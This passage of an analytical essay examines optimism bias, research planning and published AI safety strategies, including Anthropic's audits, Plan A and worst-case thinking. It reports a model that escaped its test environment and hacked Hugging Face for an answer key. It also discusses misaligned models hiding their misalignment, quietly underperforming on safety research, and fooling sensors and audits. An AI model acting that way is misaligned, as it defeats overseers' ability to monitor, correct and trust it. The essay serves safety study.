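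Arnold also had no control group. People can be too optimistic because they want something to be true (wishful thinking) or because they overrate their own reasoning (overconfidence), and Gneezy and Hoffman (2022) treat these as separate causes. To tell them apart, Arnold could have asked people with no stake in the plans to estimate how likely each was to work. Psychologists have run more careful experiments on both.

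### Forecasts about one's own work

The planning fallacy affects even people who know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. Four hadn't finished when the researchers stopped keeping records two terms later. The other 33 had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students met their best estimate. The researchers had also asked when the students would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The average answer was 48.6 days, and fewer than half the students finished by their worst-case date.

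In a second study, 104 students named tasks that they meant to finish within a week. For academic work, they were on average 74% sure of meeting their predictions, but met only 37% of them. For other jobs, such as fixing a bicycle, they were 70% sure and met 43%. The researchers told some students in advance that they would check the predictions, and those students were just as optimistic, so their optimism was probably sincere. Arnold's players, who said 70%, were similarly overconfident and did even worse.

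A third study suggests where the optimism comes from. Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about how the work would go, 3% about what might go wrong, and 1% about problems with earlier projects. This optimism doesn't require wishful thinking, because picturing a plan step by step means picturing it working.

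Reminding people of their record did not help much. In a fourth study, 123 students were given a short computer assignment. In the control group, 29% finished by the time they had predicted. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished, and 38% met their predictions, which was not a significant improvement. A third group also had to describe how they could end up finishing this assignment at their usual time. That removed the bias, and 60% met their predictions. Students who finished late tended to blame causes that were temporary and specific to the task. Arnold's players could dismiss their failures in much the same way, since a new assumption seems unrelated to the old one.

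But the group that lost its bias did not become more accurate. Its predictions were off by 1.9 days on average, about the same as everyone else's, and the errors now went in both directions. A researcher who learns about the planning fallacy and marks every plan down will be less biased but no better at telling which plans are good. Critics can also be too pessimistic. Other students who predicted how long the participants would take guessed too high.

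Researchers have since found that people underestimate how long a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks will take, according to *Backward planning*. The evidence for proposed remedies is weaker. In a 2004 experiment, students became less overconfident and planned more realistically after listing reasons they might do badly in an exam. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate this result in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* and could not.

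### Whether wanting an outcome makes it seem likelier

To test for wishful thinking, an experimenter has to control which outcome people want and see whether their expectations change. The participants must also have no influence over the outcome, because a runner who badly wants to win may train harder and so become more likely to win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, searched for experiments that met these conditions and found only 17 reports.

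Most of these experiments used packs of cards. Participants learn what share of the cards are marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them points or money, then say whether they expect to draw one. In the first experiment, from 1951, when only 10% of the cards were marked, almost half of the children taking part expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if they would lose a point. The effect is smaller in adults. Across 12 adult samples, wanting a card multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.26. If half of a group would predict a card they didn't want, about 69% would predict it if they wanted it.

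The effect vanished when the experimenters asked for a probability or a confidence rating instead of a yes or no. Over nine samples, the average difference between wanted and unwanted cards was 0.01 standard deviations. This result may be specific to cards, because anyone who knows that half the pack is marked can answer 50%. Krizan and Windschitl found seven experiments without known odds, on subjects such as darts matches and the stock market. In the five that reported enough data to combine, wanting an outcome raised its estimated probability by 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect, and the results varied widely. The other two found no effect.

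Two of these experiments are especially relevant to research plans. In one, participants stood to win $15 if a particular person won a contest at estimating numbers of dots. The prize made them more optimistic only if they had been told about a first-round win, which suggests that wishful thinking needs some supporting evidence. In the other, participants would earn more if their teammate won a trivia contest. They were too optimistic about easy topics, such as fast food chains, and too pessimistic about hard ones, such as baroque music, even though a hard topic is just as hard for the opponent. This result counts against the view that wishful thinking is strongest on the hardest problems.

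Later experiments seem to confirm the effect on yes-or-no predictions. In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues assigned each student to a side, then had them predict the outcomes of toy-car races and a computer game about coloured grids. Being on a side shifted predictions towards it by 1.11 standard deviations overall, and by more when the sides were evenly matched. Some of the same researchers had earlier tested trivia questions, where the answer is already a fact, and found no overall effect. The effect appeared only on questions so difficult that participants saw no reason to favour one answer over another, as is the case with many questions about future AI.

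In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues showed people most of a close basketball game or endurance race. They asked some viewers who would win and others who was more likely to win. The two questions are logically the same, but viewers' preferences had more influence on their answers to the first. People seem to feel freer to follow a hunch when they are asked for a prediction. Park and colleagues also mention a study of petroleum experts, many of whom predicted that a well would succeed even though they had given it less than a 30% chance.

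Two recent papers study how wishful thinking works. In *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions*, Strueder, Park and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of decision-making to the choices of 147 people who were predicting the colour of a random square. Participants needed less evidence to predict the colour they wanted, and were more inclined to interpret the evidence as favouring it. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 1,714 people. Participants were worse at recognising a pattern if it meant they might get an electric shock or lose money, particularly when the pattern was ambiguous. Paying them more to be accurate helped only if extra effort could make the pattern clearer. The bias disappeared when the patterns meant winning money, so Engelmann and colleagues concluded that negative emotions are an important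 cause. If they are right, people are probably prone to wishful thinking about AI risk, because the subject is frightening and ambiguous.

Experience may not correct the bias either. In *Hope Over Experience* (Massey et al., 2011), sports fans were as overoptimistic about their favourite teams after four months of results as after four weeks. People can get better at judging which teams are strong and still overestimate their own.

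Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed that people with a lot at stake feel aroused and mistake this for a sign that the outcome is likely, whether it is good or bad. De Molière and Harris tried to reproduce the effect in 2016 and failed, and their combined analysis favoured no effect. Melnikoff and Strohminger's 2024 argument that people shift their beliefs towards their wishes when something feels better or worse than they expected has held up better so far. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, reanalysed three of the five experiments with the excluded participants put back in, and the results held, but they did not rerun the experiments.

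Overall, wanting an outcome seems to affect what people bet on or commit to more than the probability they give when asked. So a wish alone probably doesn't explain why the players' probabilities were so far off. Each player may have settled on an assumption before believing it, because it was the only thing they could act on, and then produced a probability that made going ahead look reasonable. Arnold noticed that 70% was convenient in this way, being low enough to leave some deniability and high enough to justify trying the plan.

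### Going where progress feels possible

An assumption can also enter a plan without anyone believing it. People like to work on problems where they seem to be making progress. If they choose problems for that reason, their work will matter only if those problems turn out to be the important ones.

Arnold noticed this habit in his own practice. Levels of Baba Is You often contain objects that are easy to move into promising positions but have nothing to do with the solution. He found it faster to start from the goal and work backwards. In other games, he would make steady improvements worth 10 units, then reach a stage that required 100. On a physics puzzle, he tried several approaches, built models, and checked for things he had missed. He felt productive throughout but got the wrong answer, while his study partner, who relied more on thought experiments, got the right one.

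In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024), an alignment researcher, argues that much of alignment research goes wrong through "streetlighting", named after the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there. His example is an imaginary newcomer, Carol, who works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when its outputs look fine. Carol realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide the failures she needs to learn from. She wonders for a few seconds whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. She finds a reason only afterwards, such as that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption.

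Wentworth says that Arnold's workshop reproduced this last step "very reliably", but a few sessions are limited evidence for that. Carol's retreat is not necessarily a mistake, because a researcher with no idea how to begin on a problem should usually work on something else, as long as she remembers what she left unsolved.

### How a field selects its problems

Even if no individual flinched, the field could drift towards easy problems. Wentworth imagines two more newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves into AI governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal to have AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge who is right. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. The funders can see that he is making progress on something, but they can't easily tell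 whether it makes humanity safer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that each year 20% of the first group and 80% of the second stay. After two years, 2 people are left on the hard problems and 32 on the easy ones, so 94% of the remaining field works on easy problems. Nobody has changed their mind or made a dishonest estimate, but a newcomer who sees what most experienced people work on could still conclude that those are the problems that matter.

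Companies can select beliefs in a similar way. Wentworth describes a chief executive named Sam who wants to win the race to build advanced AI and needs a safety strategy. Sam consults Eliezer, whose views rule out racing, and Paul, whose views might permit it on a loose reading. He adopts a version of Paul's views, which becomes more favorable to racing as it spreads through the company. The names jokingly refer to real people. Neither adviser has to act in bad faith for this to happen, because when experts sincerely disagree, an employer can get a convenient assumption by choosing whom to listen to.

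This is a convincing account of how selection can work, but a much less convincing description of alignment research, because Wentworth gives no data on who works on what or why they stopped. He assumes that most of the field is streetlighting, refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, and admits that he is being unfair to the people he describes. He also concedes that the selection model would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. One reviewer on the forum thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, and that Wentworth is wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of researchers in MATS, a training programme for the field.

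Another reader, commenting under *The Field of AI Alignment*, explained the shift away from theory differently. The reader pointed out that MIRI pioneered the theoretical approach Wentworth favours, and that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people decided any work of that kind was doomed. If so, the pessimists helped drive people away from the part of the field they considered most important.

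### What tractable work can teach

The best defence of tractable work is that it teaches people things they could never learn by reasoning alone. Arnold's players failed partly because he had forbidden them to experiment. In an ordinary game, they could have pushed the unfamiliar object and discovered within a minute that their assumption was false. On this view, the exercise shows that people should avoid having to solve complicated problems on the first try, as researchers do when they run experiments on today's AI systems.

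The earlier example of plans P and Q shows how much this could be worth. Assumption A, that today's training methods also work on far more capable systems, had a 10% chance of being true. P gained 20 points if A was true and Q gained 3 if it was false, and Q was the better bet, with an expected gain of 2.8 points. Someone who could first find out whether A is true would pick P if it is and Q if it isn't, for an expected gain of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 3, or 4.7 points. Finding out is therefore worth 1.9 points, even if the experiments themselves make no system safer. A test that gives the right answer only 80% of the time would still be worth about one point.

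This defence covers only work whose results could change somebody's plan. Testing one training method on increasingly capable models might show it starting to fail. Improving the method's score on a single model provides little evidence about A, although it may be easier to publish. Another reviewer of Wentworth's post would object that this is too narrow, because researchers with good taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming at the final problem. Science has many examples, but people usually recognise that kind of taste by its results, and Arnold thinks researchers in the field are still guessing what good taste in existential safety research would be.

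The hardest case for experimenters is the step from the most capable system people can safely test to the first one they could not stop. If Carol is right about the sensors, a system at that level might pass every test because it had learned to fool the sensors. Arnold tells experimenters to be scared of this and of the risk that their work makes AI more capable. He says the same to theorists, who may get no feedback, and to people in policy, who can see some ways to use power but not whether any of them would help prevent a catastrophe.

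## Research plans that state which world they are for

Wentworth's imaginary researchers never said what their work depended on, so no result could have shown them that they should stop. A planner can avoid this by stating which favourable assumption a plan needs and what will happen to the plan if the assumption is false. Other people can then check the assumption, and the planner knows what to watch for. Stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true, and Arnold's players still overestimated how likely theirs were after naming them.

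### Playing to outs

Ladish made the best-known case for working this way in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He explained that a Magic player who is far behind almost always loses if she gives in to the temptation to limit her losses and take small gains. She does better to work out what could still let her win, either a card she might draw or one her opponent might fail to draw, and to plan for that.

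Ladish did not want people to copy the Magic player exactly. He wrote that the world is much more complex than Magic, so nobody can just wait for a particular card, and that playing to outs might mean spending most of one's time searching for them. Someone who has found none should keep looking rather than settle for the closest substitute. Ladish thought his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's and objected mainly to Yudkowsky's name for it, which made him think of terminally ill patients.

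For planning, the important part of his post is the distinction between assuming that a favoured scheme works and working on something that any successful plan would need. Suppose one researcher assumes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, will expose every deceptive system. A colleague does the same experiments because she thinks any successful plan will need some way to catch deception. If the experiments go badly, the first researcher has to explain the results away or give up the plan, while the second can look for another way to catch deception.

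Hardly anything is strictly necessary to every plan, though. Nobody would need to catch a deceptive superintelligence if governments stopped AI development altogether, or need governments to stop it if alignment turned out to be easy. Usually a researcher can say at most that many plans need a certain part, and even that estimate could be wrong. Ladish was modest in applying the idea to his own work, telling commenters that he knew of no outs but thought he knew some things that outs might require and was working on those.

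Several commenters objected that people working on AI safety don't know their outs the way a card player does. If two of the 20 cards left in her deck would save her, she knows she has a 10% chance of drawing one next turn. One commenter wanted the slogan to come with prominent warnings that an apparent out may not be one, and that the outs a person can think of may be a small share of those that exist. Someone who plays to the known outs could ruin others without noticing. A second commenter thought the advice therefore amounted to learning more about the state of the game, and that people should drop the slogan if so. A third said the most promising plans looked more like tidying a computer program without knowing where the bugs are than like waiting for a winning card.

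Ladish replied that finding outs is hard under any slogan. He also expects that in most worlds where humanity wins, some people found an out and played to it. He is probably right, but that doesn't show that playing to outs is a good policy, because it doesn't count the people who played to an out and made things worse.

Research groups could collectively make things worse even if each had chosen its out sensibly. One commenter imagined 100 people playing to their outs without shared leadership and expected them to do "a bunch of random stuff that is often at cross-purposes". Suppose ten groups each add half a percentage point to humanity's chance of survival through their own out, but each also lowers the chance of survival through every other group's out by a tenth of a point. Each group can truthfully report that its work has made its own out more likely, but together they add five points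 and take away nine, a net loss of four. Stating assumptions openly helps because groups that know what the others are relying on can at least try not to damage it.

### Scenarios by difficulty

A company that doesn't know how hard alignment is can state a plan for each level of difficulty. Anthropic did this in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). In its optimistic scenarios, the safety methods of the time were largely sufficient, and the main dangers were misuse and social disruption. In its intermediate scenarios, catastrophe was plausible, but a large scientific effort could prevent it. In its pessimistic scenarios, nobody should build a system much more capable than people, because there would be no reliable way to control it.

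Anthropic gave itself a different job depending on how hard AI safety turned out to be. If it was easy, the company would help people put AI to good use. If it was moderately hard, the company would find the dangers and develop ways to prevent them. If it was impossible, the company would collect evidence that safety methods could not prevent a disaster and warn the world's institutions so that they could stop dangerous AI from being built. Anthropic also said the main difficulty with this plan is that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist.

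Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a more concrete procedure. Developers audit a model at several points in its training, using many methods in parallel. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind part of the training and try again. The plan rests on the hypothesis that, if powerful AI arrives soon, this process is fairly likely to produce a model with no warning signs after a reasonably small number of attempts, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic says it isn't certain of this, but the idea has already motivated major parts of its safety research.

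Anthropic also says that if the attempts keep failing in consistent ways, it will change plans and explain as well as it can why alignment doesn't seem tractable. This covers the case where no model ever looks safe, but if a misaligned model passes the audits, nobody will see a reason to change plans.

How often that happens depends on how many of the audited models are misaligned, as well as on the quality of the audits. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of producing an aligned model, and the audits pass every aligned model but only 10% of the misaligned ones. Developers who keep trying will get a pass after three or four attempts on average, but 29% of the models that pass will be misaligned (0.08 ÷ 0.28).

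Adding audits helps if they miss different things. Five independent audits that each miss 10% of misaligned models would together miss one in 100,000. If all five share a blind spot that hides 5% of misaligned models, together they will miss at least 5%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines this problem for alignment techniques in general, since researchers increasingly hope that several imperfect safeguards will cover one another's failures.

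Critics of company plans want more fallbacks of the kind Anthropic described. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* rates Google's April 2025 plan as the best from any leading AI company, but lists eight conditions that must all be true for it to work. Two of them are that capabilities will improve without unexpectedly large jumps and that Google's tests can reveal a dangerous ability if a model has one. It calls on companies to publish what they will do if a step fails, and to combine measures that depend on different conditions. Google combines measures this way in one place, where it tries to prevent a model from pursuing harmful goals and also plans to limit the damage if one does.

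Anthropic's exit condition would be more convincing with a threshold. The phrase "repeatedly failing in consistent ways" leaves the company to decide when that has happened, and the company makes money from the models it would be warning people about. If it said before running the audits which results would change its mind, outsiders could hold it to that.

### Plans by political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, sorted possible worlds by how hard people are trying to make AI safe. Plan A is for a world in which governments reach a strong international agreement and slow AI down for years. Plan B is for a world in which the US government protects American companies' lead, giving them one to three years for safety work. In Plan C, the leading company is several months ahead and uses much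 of that time for safety work, without much government help. Plan D is for roughly today's world, where perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to get safety measures adopted.

Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. He later raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, which still leaves a large gap.

The order of the plans helps a researcher who has misjudged which world they are in. A safety measure that ten people can get adopted at an indifferent company will still be usable if governments become serious, although something better may replace it. But a research programme that needs ten years is little use to a company three months ahead of its rivals. Anyone working towards Plan A should therefore say which parts of the work would still be useful without an agreement.

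AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) develops Plan A into a detailed scenario. It uses Greenblatt's letters slightly differently, to label the options of a US president around 2029 rather than levels of political will. The president can make a deal with China (A), sabotage Chinese AI to gain time (B), use the American lead for safety work (C) or race (D). A fifth option, Plan S, is to shut down development. In the recommended deal, the two countries inspect each other's data centres and prevent AI from rapidly improving itself, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

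In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, said the authors think something like Plan A has a 5–20% chance of happening. He put the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. Together, these estimates imply only a 4–17% chance that the world will both adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. The authors recommend it anyway because they think the alternatives are worse. Stating the odds makes it clear that the plan is conditional and not a forecast.

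Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the text, is equally frank about its largest favourable assumption. In *Introducing Plan A*, he explains that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when they have an incentive to. A reader who doubts that America would choose so well can see which assumption to dispute.

Plan A also covers what happens if the deal collapses. By then, both countries would have much more computing power than when they signed it, so a new race would go faster than the old one. To prevent such a race, each country would put its new data centres where its rival could destroy them without starting a war. For example, the US might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the two countries never reach a deal, Plans B and C are possible fallbacks. Greenblatt thinks that even a partial or badly executed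 Plan A would help, because verification and transparency achieve a lot by themselves.

Readers found other assumptions that were less explicit. One commenter under the announcement thought the scenario required politicians to have accepted the safety community's view of AI by 2028, including that AI is closely connected with competition between the US and China. The commenter wrote that most politicians regard AI and that competition as separate issues. The commenter also asked why no president in the scenario takes over the AI companies, since that might be more popular than any of the plans.

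Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) reports that Richard Ngo, who helped to improve the scenario, called it "selectively optimistic" and found it hard to tell which events were goals and which were there for realism. Critics quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* said that so much detail can make a story seem more coherent than it is. The authors replied that planning is valuable even if events never follow the plan, and they have published a supplement that separates their hopes from their expectations. Without that separation, readers don't know which events would count against the plan.

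Plan A also provides a real case of people working at cross-purposes, in which two people hope for the same sudden rise in political will but each would try to use it to pass a law that the other opposes. A commenter under AI Futures Project's announcement defended planning for such a rise as "playing to our outs", but wanted almost the opposite of Plan A. Plan A requires companies to publish their research. The commenter feared that researchers would publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and so wanted governments to require security clearances and punish people who share discoveries. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, although he was open to stricter rules if their drawbacks could be limited.

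### Preparing for the worst case

Assumptions can also be pessimistic. Security researchers often assume that whatever can go wrong will, and many alignment researchers do the same. Buck Shlegeris argued in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that people have several reasons for this and often confuse them. He suggested telling the reasons apart by how a person should respond when told their scenario is far-fetched.

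| Reason for assuming the worst | What the person has to defend |
|---|---|
| An opponent is searching for weaknesses | The opponent exists, and there are weaknesses it could find |
| Most of the possible outcomes are bad | The estimate of how many are bad |
| The solution should work in any situation | The problem is still solvable in its hardest form |
| Work has more effect in worse worlds | The extra effect outweighs the low probability of those worlds |
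| Many unlikely failures add up | Preventing each one is worth the trouble |

Shlegeris had recently noticed that he was mixing up the first two reasons himself. A misaligned AI would look for any way past its overseers, so closing nine loopholes out of ten achieves little. But training doesn't search for dangerous models, so if half the models it could produce are safe, there is a 50% chance of getting a safe one. Anything that makes dangerous models rarer reduces the risk.

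Mary Phuong, another safety researcher, suggested a simpler distinction between believing that things will go badly and choosing to work on the cases where they do. Only the first two reasons in the table are about what to believe. The others support a working assumption, which a person can make without thinking it likely.

The third reason comes from cryptography, where the inventors of public-key encryption assumed that an eavesdropper could read every message. They didn't think this was usually true, but a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works when nobody is listening. If they had found the problem impossible, they would have learned that people needed some other way to stop eavesdroppers. So a worst-case assumption usually does little harm if it is false. The main risk is spending years on an impossible version of a problem when the ordinary version can be solved.

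The fourth reason leads to opposite conclusions for optimists and pessimists. Shlegeris supposed that humanity's chance of survival, p, follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and steepest in the middle. Each unit of alignment progress then adds the same amount to the log-odds of survival, but the gain in percentage points is proportional to p × (1 − p). This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same work raises the chance of survival about 25 times as much when p is 50%. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% should therefore pay special attention to worlds that are worse than expected, and someone with a p(doom) of 95% to worlds that are better.

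A pessimist still has to consider how likely the better worlds are. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that survival is only 1% likely and a 10% chance that it is 50% likely. Work that helps only in the better case is worth 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025, while work that helps only in the worse case is worth 0.9 × 0.0099, or about 0.009, so she should work on the better case. If the better case had only a 3% chance, work on it would be worth 0.0075 and work on the worse case 0.0096, so she should work on the worse one. Her p(doom) would be about 94% in the first example and 98% in the second, so two pessimists could disagree about which work to do.

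Shlegeris illustrated the last reason with a terrorist who joins the workers labelling an AI's training data and corrupts it. He didn't think this was likely, but he guessed that there might be 100 equally plausible scenarios. If each had a 0.5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 39%. Someone can therefore have a good reason to work on preventing the terrorist scenario even if they think it will probably never happen.

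### The assumption that AI will do the safety research

Many current plans, including Google's and Plan A, depend on the favourable assumption that AI systems will do much of the alignment research. In Plan A's scenario, the US and China pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and then set billions of them to work on alignment. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone, but he found it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed could solve the problem in a few years.

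This is several assumptions in one. AI systems must be able to produce useful ideas, and someone must be able to tell which ideas are good. The systems must also make an honest effort, or their overseers must notice when they don't. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* adds that companies must devote enough computing power to safety despite more profitable uses, and that AI must be able to solve the problem before it becomes capable enough to threaten humanity. AI might not be able to do so if people need moral progress before they can specify how AI should behave and unaligned AI can't contribute to that progress.

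The hope that AI will produce useful ideas rests partly on how useful it already is. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says today's models are slightly misaligned but still easy enough to get useful work from. He expects this to become harder as models improve, because they will act more independently, scheme more coherently and have more unfamiliar options. The AIs doing research in the scenario would have changed somewhat in these ways, but he hopes not so much that they would work against people completely.

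Even if the ideas are good, someone has to recognise them. Kokotajlo points out that this is relatively easy in capabilities research, because good ideas produce models that perform better. In safety research, some of the worst failures may stay hidden until it is too late to correct them, so people often have to judge a proposal without results that show whether it works.

Poor judgment does more harm as AI systems produce more ideas. Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 proposals and chooses one through ten rounds of pairwise comparisons. If the judge picks the better proposal 80% of the time, the best one has about an 11% chance of winning all ten rounds. At 60%, the chance falls to 0.6%. These figures are too pessimistic because real judges would find it easier to recognise an outstanding proposal, but a billion AI researchers would produce far more than 1,024 proposals.

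Developers would also struggle to tell how good an AI judge is. They could check whether it agrees with experts, but nobody yet knows which proposals would make advanced AI safer. If Wentworth is right that most of the field works on the wrong problems, a model with excellent judgment might often disagree with the experts, and its developers would have no obvious way to tell it apart from a model with bad judgment.

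According to 80,000 Hours, the model that attacked Hugging Face used previously unknown security flaws to get out of its test environment, then hacked the company in search of an answer key. That took skill, so the incident supports the assumption that AI will be capable enough to help with alignment research. But it weakens the assumption that AI will make an honest effort at the work it is given. An AI system graded on its alignment results might also look for a way to earn the grade without doing the research.

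A lack of effort can be much harder to notice than hacking another company, which leaves traces. Kokotajlo warns that misaligned models that understand their situation might hide their misalignment until they no longer need to. If such a model quietly held back on safety research, people might see only a lack of progress and conclude that the problem was hard. That conclusion could trigger Anthropic's exit, which depends on recognising that alignment isn't tractable.

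*Introducing Plan A* doesn't assume that the plan's AI researchers would be fully aligned. They would work in data centres they could not escape, and AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything they did. People would also read the models' written reasoning and keep testing the security. These measures are mainly meant to stop a model from escaping or causing damage. Preventing a model from quietly doing poor research is harder, because the overseers have to know what good research looks like. Alexander accepts that the models may fake good work at first, and expects early research to focus on making them trustworthy enough to do the rest.

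Nate Soares doubts that this would succeed. In his reaction to Plan A, which Mowshowitz quotes, he predicts that people and AI systems working together on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is likely that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. But he doesn't regard the attempt as hopeless, because he thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

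The assumption is safest for problems that people already know how to measure, because they can test a proposed fix without trusting the system that proposed it, as long as that system can't tamper with the test. Researchers who want to rely on AI could therefore do a lot of good by finding ways to measure more of the failures they fear.

Whether AI researchers would get enough time and computing power depends on which of Greenblatt's worlds they are in. Under Plan A, if they make no progress or nobody can trust their results, the pause can continue indefinitely. Under Plan C, a company in the same position has a few months before its rivals catch up, and Kokotajlo thinks three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment, even with expert-level AI help.

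## Whether action needs hope

An honest plan is useless if its odds are so poor that nobody can bear to carry it out. This worry leads to an argument for being more hopeful than the evidence warrants:

1. Preventing an AI catastrophe takes years of sustained effort.
2. People can't sustain that effort without hope.
3. They can't hope for something unless they think it has a fair chance of happening.
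4. An accurate estimate of humanity's chances is too low to count as fair.
5. So people working on the problem should adopt a more hopeful estimate.

The comparison of plans P and Q does not rebut this argument, because a researcher who has stopped working will carry out neither. The first step is uncontroversial. The fourth depends on whose estimate is right. Someone who shares Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance of takeover within three years may not need a more optimistic one to keep working. The argument matters most to people whose estimates are closer to Yudkowsky's.

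### Hoping without better odds

The best-known defenders of hope don't accept the conclusion. The most upvoted reply to Yudkowsky's April 2022 post rejected his slogan "regardless of the odds of success". Its writer felt that trying to help humanity die with dignity meant giving up, and expected to fight less hard for dignity than for a future worth wanting, giving the example of a volcano lair with catgirls. When someone in the thread seemed to read this as a challenge to Yudkowsky's estimate of the probability of doom, another commenter answered that the claim was about psychology.

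Ladish also defended hope in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, writing that hope and long odds "aren't mutually exclusive". Thinking about a glorious future helps him get up in the morning, and he no longer lets his mood depend on how grim the situation looks. He was very confident that the dignity slogan was bad for his own motivation, but much less confident that his alternative would suit people in general.

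Ladish also had some evidence that pessimism discourages people. He had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan will fail. Ladish was fairly sure the effect was real but did not know how large it was.

A low estimate of survival may not have caused the damage, though. "All your plans will fail" is a judgment on the researcher's own work. Someone who gives humanity a 5% chance can feel that their work is raising it, while someone who says 95% can feel useless. If the researcher had lost faith in their own contribution, a lower p(doom) would not have restored it. Hearing which parts of their plans were sound might have helped more.

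Other readers found the bad news motivating. One commenter wrote that the April post and a report on unworkable alignment strategies had convinced them that nobody knew what to do, which finally persuaded them to work on alignment themselves. Another said the post had brought them to tears. A writer on a related forum pointed to survival video games, in which the attacks get harder until the player loses. Many people try hard at these games although they know they can't win. The writer admitted that these players can at least tell whether they lasted longer than last time. Alignment researchers often have no such measure of progress.

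These cases show that some people can work without expecting to succeed, but not how common such people are. People who lost heart and left the field are less likely to write comments about it. The argument's second step also needs only the weaker claim that many of the people whose work matters would stop without hope.

### What counts as hope

Many philosophers have defined hope as wanting something and believing that it is possible but not certain. On this standard account, someone who wants humanity to survive and gives it a 1% chance already has hope, so the third step of the argument is false.

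This definition makes the argument easy to win, but hope in this sense may not motivate anybody. Two people can want the same outcome equally and agree that it is 1% likely, yet one hopes for it while the other despairs, and the definition doesn't capture the difference between them.

The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 1999 that the missing part is attention. A person who hopes for something spends time imagining it, and Bovens argued that this can be valuable even if the hope comes to nothing, partly because imagining a good outcome is pleasant. Ladish's glorious future fits this description. An outcome doesn't have to be likely for people to imagine it, either. But imagining it may tempt them to overestimate its probability, and the experiments below suggest that it can also make them less energetic.

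Philip Pettit's 2004 account of hope bears more directly on work. In his view, hope in its full sense means acting as if a desired prospect were likely without believing that it is. He compared it to precaution, in which people act as if things will turn out worse than they expect. This kind of hope keeps people from having to reconsider their effort whenever the evidence changes. A researcher who lowers her estimate after a bad week of AI news can record the new figure and continue with the experiment she had planned.

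If Pettit is right, people can be motivated without changing their estimate of the chance of survival, and the argument fails at its third step in a way that does help them act. But acting as if survival were likely is safe only if it affects how hard they work and not which plan they choose. Otherwise, they may choose P over Q for the reasons given earlier. The next section discusses whether people can keep plans and predictions apart for years.

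The third step is partly true. *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future* (Oettingen and Mayer, 2002) studied graduates looking for jobs, students with a crush on a classmate, students facing an exam, and patients having a hip replaced. People who judged success more likely put in more effort and did better over the following weeks or months. This is a correlation, and a well-qualified graduate is more likely both to expect a job and to get one. Still, it would be surprising if expecting to succeed had no effect on effort.

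All of these people were judging their chances at something they were personally trying to do. For an alignment researcher, the equivalent is her chance of finishing an experiment or answering a question, which could easily be 60% even if she gives humanity a 5% chance of survival. She can keep this expectation high by choosing her next task well, without adjusting her p(doom). But choosing tasks this way risks the streetlighting that Wentworth described, in which people drift towards whatever they can finish.

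### James's climber

The best case for believing more than the evidence supports comes from the philosopher William James. In an 1882 essay, he imagined a climber in the Alps who can escape only by making a terrible leap. The climber will probably make it if he trusts himself, but if he doubts himself, he will hesitate until he is exhausted and trembling, then jump in despair and fall. James concluded that in such a case it is wise "to believe what one desires", because believing it helps make it true. *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism* (Tenney, Logg and Moore, 2015) quotes this conclusion at the start.

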